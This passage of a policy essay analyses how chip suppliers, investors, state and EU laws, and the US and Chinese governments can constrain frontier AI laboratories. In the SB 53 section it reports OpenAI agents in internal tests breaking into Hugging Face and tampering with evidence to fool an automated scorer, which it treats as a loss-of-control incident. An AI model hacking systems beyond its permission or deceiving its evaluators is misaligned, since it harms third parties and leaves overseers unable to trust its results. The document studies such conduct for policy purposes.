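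The last rule covers chips that have already left the United States, and it may exceed the department's legal powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals.

### What Nvidia argued, and what it shipped

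Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to sell the H200 in China. He argued that AI around the world should run on American technology, and that shutting American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

The second argument is weaker than it looks, because Beijing kept encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips after Washington allowed the sales. The first has some merit. Chinese companies that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia came to depend on hardware that Washington could later cut off, and it has now begun to do so. But they could train models on those chips in the meantime, and Washington cannot cut off access to chips that are already in Chinese data centres.

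Between December 2025 and May 2026, Nvidia, AMD and other sellers asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. But the released records mark the approved orders as "not shipped", according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

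Few chips seem to have arrived at first. In May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none, and they had held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that a Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

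Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At roughly $30,000 per H200, that would be about 80,000 chips. Yet Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Those would be worth about $18 billion, so if both reports are right, that quarter's sales did not include most of them. The number that reached the mainland is uncertain, but probably far below the number Washington approved.

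Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had resigned days earlier, after reports about his private life raised security concerns. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after hearing from senior officials and hours after President Trump called for his return, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. The halt may not last, because Huang had been the leading advocate of the sales. The episode suggests that a president can influence who runs the most important designer of AI chips without using export rules.

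Governments have thus used suppliers' power to steer AI, but mostly to decide which country leads. The export rules do not slow American laboratories, and Mint even expects American companies to rent the chips that Chinese customers have to give up. A larger lead might let American laboratories be more careful, but it would not require them to be.

### What the money could demand

Anthropic made compute agreements worth as much as $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though plans on that scale can change. If Anthropic spread its payments evenly over ten years, it would owe about $1 billion a week, and its six-week delay to pretraining would cover about $6 billion worth of computing power. Anthropic would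 not lose all of that, because it can use the chips for customers or safety research instead. But a company that pays for chips whether or not it uses them has a strong reason to keep using them to make money.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors will not let the labs slow down. That seems too strong, because Anthropic's shares rose despite its delay. Investors may tolerate a short delay that they think will prevent an expensive accident.

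Large funds have a selfish reason to want caution. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and a hasty release would earn one laboratory $10 billion but cost other companies $20 billion through cyberattacks. The fund would gain $100 million on the laboratory and lose $200 million on the rest. A founder whose wealth is all in the laboratory would only gain. But this gives funds a reason to prevent harm to companies, and most harm to people would not reduce a fund's returns.

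Rosenbacke and colleagues want such funds to ask every laboratory who can stop a dangerous project, publish which ones answered, and vote accordingly. Votes will achieve little at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority. Investors have more power before they invest. OpenAI's investors used that power in 2024 to push for its restructuring, but they were protecting their returns rather than the public.

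There are few clear examples of investors demanding safety. At Apple's annual meeting in 2024, a trade union federation proposed that the company report on its use of AI, but the proposal failed with 37.5% of the votes. Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI required an independent panel to verify any claim to have built AGI. The panel was an outside check, but it mattered to Microsoft because the company's commercial rights depended on the panel's finding.

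Insurers have gone a little further. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to an audit of their safety and security. American insurers have done something similar since the 1860s, when they began to inspect steam boilers before covering them. But the company's insurance is for businesses that use agents, not for training frontier models. An insurer also wouldn't have much reason to prevent the worst disasters. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses no more from a $100 billion catastrophe than from a $1 billion accident.

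Suppliers and investors are often the same companies. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such companies can press for caution as both suppliers and investors, but they would lose money in both roles if a laboratory slowed down.

### Whether a supplier answers for its customers

A chip maker can say that it sells general-purpose goods and that its customers decide how to use them. People don't blame a power company when someone uses its electricity to commit fraud on a computer. This defence is often right, because commerce would be impossible if sellers were responsible for everything their buyers did.

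Two American court cases show when a supplier shares responsibility for a buyer's crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers as part of the distillers' conspiracy. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a mail-order company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. Morphine was a restricted drug, and the company knew from the size of the orders that the doctor was distributing it illegally.

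AI chips have many harmless uses, but a supplier that sells them by the ten thousand usually knows who is buying and roughly why. A seller should be suspicious when an unknown firm in Southeast Asia orders $510 million worth of servers. Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*. Megaspeed is a Singapore company under investigation over possible smuggling. The US government did not blacklist it until November 2026, so a supplier can act before a government does.

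The law now makes it harder for suppliers to claim they did not know they needed a licence. If a foreign data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, the November rule presumes that the supplier knew. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip manufacturers also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the US government has not approved or authorised the designer.

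A supplier's knowledge matters less when the customer is a frontier laboratory. The two court cases concerned crimes, but training a frontier model is legal, and a supplier can't be an accomplice if nobody has committed a wrong. Market power is the better argument for a duty here. Nvidia can at least claim that refusing to supply a laboratory would make no difference, because AMD might supply it instead, but TSMC can't easily claim this. On David Miller's theory, being able to help can be enough to create a duty, so TSMC could have a duty to help prevent a catastrophe even if it has done nothing wrong.

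### Whether suppliers may decide who builds AI

If TSMC refused to make chips for any laboratory that would not admit embedded evaluators, AI development might be safer, but no voter chose TSMC to regulate AI. TSMC could also use this power to punish a laboratory for its politics, either by its own choice or under pressure from a government. Amazon and Google would have a conflict of interest, since they build models that compete with those of their cloud customers. If several suppliers agreed to refuse together, they might also break competition law.

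Businesses often turn customers away, but if TSMC refused an AI laboratory, the refusal would amount to a ban, because the laboratory would have almost nowhere else to go. By contrast, when Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025, the unit could look for another cloud company. Microsoft acted after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said that its terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and it did not need a government's permission to enforce them.

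Market power gives a supplier a duty to act, but it also weakens the supplier's right to act as it pleases. A dominant supplier can meet that duty and respect that limit by publishing its conditions in advance, applying them to every customer and letting customers appeal to somebody independent. For example, it could require laboratories to keep their own published safety commitments instead of writing rules for them. It needs no special standing to report a suspicious order to the authorities and let them decide.

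## Frontier AI laws in American states and the European Union

A legislature has a better claim than TSMC to set conditions for AI companies, because citizens elect it and can replace it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at frontier laboratories. The three states mostly require companies to publish safety plans and follow them. The EU's AI Act sets its own duties and gives officials some power over particular models.

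### Why California's first bill failed

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have gone further than any current American law. Developers of the largest models would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off any model they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Some duties would have applied before training began, and others would have applied to companies that supplied the computing power.

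Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and imposed strict standards on even basic tasks if a large model performed them. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and rejected the view that California had no role in the matter.

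Business groups, including CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the bill would have stifled innovation. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the veto a setback for anyone who believed in overseeing huge corporations and said Newsom had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much.

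Newsom's objection to regulating models by size probably does not explain his veto of SB 1047, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but developers know it in advance and can't easily dispute it. The bills differ much more in what they require. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for taking too little care, while SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose the precautions they take.

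### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. GPT-4 probably used about a fifth of that. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer, and one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives large developers five main duties:

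- *Framework.* Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models inside the company.
- *Release report.* Publish a summary of the risk assessments for each new frontier model no later than its release.
- *Internal use.* Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
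- *Incidents.* Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.
- *Honesty.* Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework.

A large developer that fails in any of these duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. A start-up could therefore raise billions from investors, train a frontier model before selling anything, and face no penalty under the act for hiding an incident.

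The duty to follow the framework makes voluntary promises legally binding, so a company that quietly breaks them violates the act. However, the company writes the framework itself, so it can make weak promises. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A laboratory that wanted to drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February, could do so legally by publishing the change and explaining why.

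Earlier drafts of the California bill were stricter. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, kept assessments of internal use from the public, and limited some types of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the bill.

The last of those amendments matters for cases like the attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a model's escape from control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or amounts to a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt in the July attack. It might fall under one other category, which covers a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did tamper with evidence, but apparently only to fool the automated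 scorer. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that SB 53 did not require the company to report the best-known loss-of-control incident so far. A law meant to give early warning should cover near misses, as aviation rules do.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought its obligations were too broad and not specific enough, so legislators rewrote it to resemble California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

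Its most useful change is that a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company whose staff have all the facts but have not put them together could say that it has not discovered one. OpenAI was roughly in that position in early July.

The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Developers pay for the office, which can write further reporting rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

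A clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* could make it harder to assign blame. It provides that nothing in the act prevents a large developer from arguing that another person, organisation or factor may be responsible for the harm. Defendants can usually argue this anyway, and sometimes they are right. But the clause invites the problem of many hands, even though the law's purpose is to hold someone responsible.

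Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the act. Under the audit rules described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid the auditor from copying material or taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

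This kind of auditor checks whether the company did what it said it would, not whether the model is safe. If a framework says that staff will test each model for hacking ability, the auditor can check whether they did. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily. The audit may still be useful because it must also assess whether the company has named senior people to carry out the framework and given them real authority. At OpenAI, such a check might have revealed before July that warnings were not reaching the people who decided whether to continue.

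Other legislators had considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. New York's bill originally included one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier draft of SB 53 did too, though only from 2030, to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called a "nascent industry" time to grow. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors even in 2028, because few accountants understand AI safety and few AI safety researchers have conducted a formal audit.

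California addressed this shortage in September 2026 with two more laws. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets the state recognise independent verification organisations, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee likened to "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. Laboratories could use the scheme to prove that they are careful, but it is voluntary, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, so reckless ones can ignore it. Its main effect may be to train the auditors Illinois will need.

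### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many uses of AI, but its most relevant rules here cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though the developer can contest this. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

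A developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company trained it. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

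Because the requirement to "assess and reduce systemic risks" is vague, the Commission had independent experts draw up a code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must send the Commission a safety framework and a report on each model, and in most cases must let qualified outsiders evaluate the model. It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

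OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. Musk's SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

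### Whom the laws name and what they reach

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
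| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the code usually requires outside evaluation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Can officials stop a model? | No | No | No | They can take it off the EU market |

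All four laws hold the company responsible rather than any person in it. This fits Christian List's view that a well-organised company can itself bear responsibility, but it leaves open who inside the company must answer for its decisions. New York and Illinois require each large developer to name three contacts, but only to receive questions from officials, not to answer for decisions. The European code is better on this point because signatories must allocate responsibility for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. But an engineer or director who ignores a warning faces no penalty under any of the four laws.

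The three state laws cover some of the work inside a laboratory. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, its framework must cover internal use, and it must send the state summaries of its assessments of that use. But none of the laws requires a company to prove that training is safe before starting it. It is unclear how far the European Union's AI Act covers internal use. The act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers could argue that most of the act did not yet apply. That is a serious gap if, as Amodei fears, the greatest danger comes from models that help to build their successors.

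In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, which mostly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* gives officials no power to reject a statement because the model is dangerous, and a company that files nothing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Only the European Commission can remove a model, and only from the EU. None of these laws lets officials block training itself, a power Amodei wants the federal government to have.

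### What the maximum penalties are worth

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue breaks its own safety framework. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, or about 13 minutes of the developer's revenue. The EU's cap of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. In Illinois, if the developer went a year without filing a disclosure statement, it would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, or less than five minutes' revenue.

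Suppose that skipping a promised safety test would let the company release a model early and earn an extra $200 million. The Californian penalty would be too small to deter the company even if it were certain to pay. The company would expect to lose money by skipping the test if it thought it had more than a one-in-six chance of paying the full European fine.

That comparison makes the EU law look somewhat stronger than it is. A fine must be proportionate to the violation, so the Commission will rarely impose the maximum, and a company can challenge any fine in court. California's penalty may also deter more than its size suggests, because a finding that a company lied about its safeguards would embarrass it in front of customers and investors and might help injured people who sue under other laws. But if embarrassment is the main deterrent, the fine itself adds little. California's original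 $10 million penalty would have been only slightly better, at about two hours' revenue. A penalty set as a share of revenue would grow with the companies.

### Enforcement so far

There has been little enforcement under any of these laws. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this and said the framework required them only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute illustrates a weakness in the act, since a company that words its framework vaguely gets the benefit of the doubt.

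California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November is the most serious enforcement step by any of the three states. Whatever other laws the suit relies on, SB 53 could add little in penalties. Even if each of the 80 incidents the attorney general cites violated the act once, the total would be at most $80 million. The act's first annual summaries of incidents and employees' reports are due in January 2027, but they will be anonymous and combined, so they will not show which company did what. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

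The European Commission's clearest response under its new powers has been the special meeting of its scientific panel in October. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission is not known to have fined a developer or ordered a model withdrawn under the rules for general-purpose AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Musk's X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, but it did so under a separate law on online platforms. Regulators often take years to bring a first case, so little can be concluded from a few quiet months. Delay matters more in AI than in slower-moving fields, however, because a laboratory may release several new models before a regulator finishes investigating one.

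### Whether different rules are a problem

The three American state laws are fairly similar so far, although companies often complain that they will face a patchwork of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. A company can satisfy all three states by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments before the audits begin.

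The complaint would be stronger if many more states passed such laws, particularly if their rules conflicted. For example, one state might require a company to keep records that another required it to delete. But most differences between rules are in how strict they are, so a company that follows the strictest rule complies with the others too.

The officials who receive the reports may not understand them, which is a more troubling weakness. California and Illinois send theirs to emergency agencies, which usually deal with fires, floods and earthquakes, and New York sends its reports to a financial regulator. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they have to cover the whole act. An official who reads a company's summary of its own risk assessment needs to know what is missing from it, but governments can't match what frontier laboratories pay people with that expertise.

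New York's fees partly address regulators' lack of expertise, since a regulator with its own income can hire specialists. Registered auditors could also help, though they would come from the same small group of experts that the laboratories want to hire. The lack of expertise is a better reason for paying regulators properly than for having none, because experts have no reason to work for a state that is waiting for them before it passes a law.

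### Whether companies will leave

A company might avoid strict rules by keeping its products out of the places that have them. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, although the dispute was mainly about privacy law. Leaving is less attractive in California, where 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based when Newsom wrote his veto message. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major developer in the world. To avoid these laws, a company would have to give up three of the richest markets in the United States.

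Threats to leave also deserve some suspicion, since a company loses nothing by making one. CalChamber warned that SB 1047 would put California's place as the centre of AI at "tremendous risk". OpenAI and Anthropic are still in San Francisco under SB 53, which suggests that disclosure rules alone don't drive laboratories away. This doesn't refute CalChamber's warning, because SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53.

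The EU's power to close its market works best against harms that come through that market. If a company keeps a dangerous model out of the EU, ordinary users there can't use it to defraud Europeans, but the Commission loses most of its power over the company, and Europeans remain exposed to attacks launched from elsewhere. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, were still in internal tests, so a ban on selling them in Europe would not have protected Hugging Face.

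### The fight over federal preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Its supporters argue that AI is a national business and a matter of national security, so Congress should write one set of rules. Another fair argument for preemption is that if the California, New York and Illinois laws work as a national standard, legislators in those states are making decisions for people in Texas who cannot vote for them.

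The states can reply that protecting their own residents is a normal part of their job, and that Congress could have acted first. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, compared it to the safeguards governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026). Texans also benefit from a rule that makes a laboratory more careful everywhere, and the rule burdens them little.

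The federal government has tried to block state AI laws through both Congress and the courts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened some of them with the loss of federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. Blocking one requires either an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

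Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois and California passed their new laws the following summer. In June 2026 Trump signed another order, which Latham & Watkins describes as creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. No court is known to have struck down SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and Congress has not passed a law to override them. The industry draft from October would override some state AI laws, while Amodei's principles would mostly set a federal minimum.

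Whether the rules set a minimum or a maximum matters more than whether they are federal. A federal minimum with real penalties would protect people in every state and still let California experiment. A federal maximum might be acceptable if it were strict, but one that replaced the state laws with a voluntary review would leave laboratories with fewer duties than they have now. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government" when he signed SB 813 and AB 1405.

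The state laws already allow for a compromise. California and New York can let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also required independent audits.

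## The American and Chinese governments

The American and Chinese governments are in a stronger position than the states or the European Commission because nearly all frontier laboratories operate within their borders. None of the state laws lets an official block the training of a model, and the Commission can only keep a model out of Europe.

### What each government could do

| Power | United States | China |
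|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Congress could require a licence to train a frontier model but has not | Companies already need official clearance before offering many AI services to the public |
| Procurement | Agencies can refuse to buy from a careless laboratory | Agencies can do the same, and state-owned companies are also large customers |
| Emergency powers | The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders first and demand information from companies | Security laws are broad, and courts do not overrule the leadership |
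| Control of companies | Mostly informal pressure | Party committees inside companies, small state shareholdings and regulators who can halt a business overnight |

An American president who wanted to stop all frontier training would probably need approval from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Presidents can take smaller steps alone. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, though President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

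China's leaders face fewer obstacles than America's. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling about $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to start. Ant was one of China's most valuable companies, so the government could presumably stop a training run too.

The United States has more power than China over the frontier as a whole because its laboratories are ahead. If the American laboratories all stopped, the frontier would not advance until a Chinese company caught up, whereas it would advance about as fast as before if only the Chinese laboratories stopped.

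### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. "Super intelligence" is just the Trump administration's new name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use the term wherever the law allowed.

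The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

- *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
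- *An internal team.* Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- *An outside auditor or evaluator.* This person or firm independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord covers training as well as release, and the promise about hacking addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face breach. But an auditor who checks only whether controls operate as intended will pass a company whose controls were designed to do very little. Illinois's audits have the same weakness, but the state at least sets rules for auditors' independence and access. As Business Standard points out, the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no set testing method. The companies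 will meet to agree on standards themselves.

None of the four layers includes a deadline, a penalty or a power to stop a model. The auditor reports to the company's board, so the only forum, which in Mark Bovens's definition of accountability is the body an actor must answer to, is inside the company. OpenAI already had a safety committee and outside assessors of some kind, so it might have needed to change little.

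*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements and that Trump himself called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. A company that publicly promised an audit and never had one might be sued for deceiving its customers, but the promises are so general that it would be hard to show that a company had broken one.

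A moral commitment can still matter. The accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the philosopher Margaret Gilbert has studied joint commitments for decades. She argues that even two people who agree to go for a walk together owe it to each other to keep going, and that each may rebuke the other for wandering off. Her view gives any signatory standing to rebuke another that fails to hire an auditor, though a rival's rebuke is a weak sanction.

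Trump also signed the accord, but its four layers include no duties for the government. The text makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely". A company and its rivals could therefore keep every promise in the accord while training models as fast as they liked.

### Trump's refusal to slow down

The accord does not address the pace of AI development, which is consistent with President Trump's policy. At a summit in Shenzhen, China, in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed watching.

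Much of the monitoring is voluntary or secret. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, provides for classified tests of AI models alongside the voluntary review. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, because Congress was writing rules without having seen it. Some test methods should stay secret, since publishing a way to measure bioweapons knowledge could help people acquire it. But the administration could keep those methods secret and still publish who conducts the reviews and what happens when a model does badly.

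On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". AI laboratories, other governments and Congress now have an official to contact or question. But no federal law lets an official block a model because it is dangerous, so Clayton must rely mainly on advice, access to intelligence and the president's attention.

By 1 December the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI had published calls for limits on frontier AI, and Amodei had asked for a federal power to block training. The administration can therefore no longer argue that regulation would be forced on an unwilling industry. David Sacks answers that the leading laboratories want rules that protect their lead. If he is right, the accord should worry him more than a statute would, because under the accord the leading companies write the standards in their own meetings. Congress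 could hold hearings, listen to smaller companies and have the standards written by an agency that no AI company controls.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026 the government had used its power to make a laboratory less cautious. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract, to invoke the Defense Production Act, or to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for companies that might let an enemy sabotage military systems.

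Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the designation, which also threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

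The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters elect the president, Congress passes the laws on surveillance and war, and nobody elected Amodei to add to those laws. OpenAI similarly argued that democratic governments should have the final word. But the government was free to buy from another company, and soon did. Punishing Anthropic went much further, because it pressured a company for declining to sell a particular service.

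The dispute also suggests that Washington can influence laboratories without new laws. The government threatened a large part of one company's business within days. A president could use procurement just as forcefully to demand embedded evaluators, and would be on firmer legal ground if he set the condition in advance for every bidder. But the dispute also points to a risk in giving the government power to block training. An official who can stop a dangerous model might use that power against a company that had annoyed the president, so the law would need published criteria and a quick appeal to a court.

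### China's rules

China's binding national rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, when the United States had none. Companies whose publicly available services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical document, developers should test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content, and rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026.

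These rules let Chinese officials refuse a product before release, which American officials cannot do. But most of the 31 risks concern what a model might say, such as content that undermines the state or discriminates. The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model capable of running large cyberattacks and use it internally without clearance under those rules. A government-backed framework from 2025 discusses loss of control, but it isn't binding.

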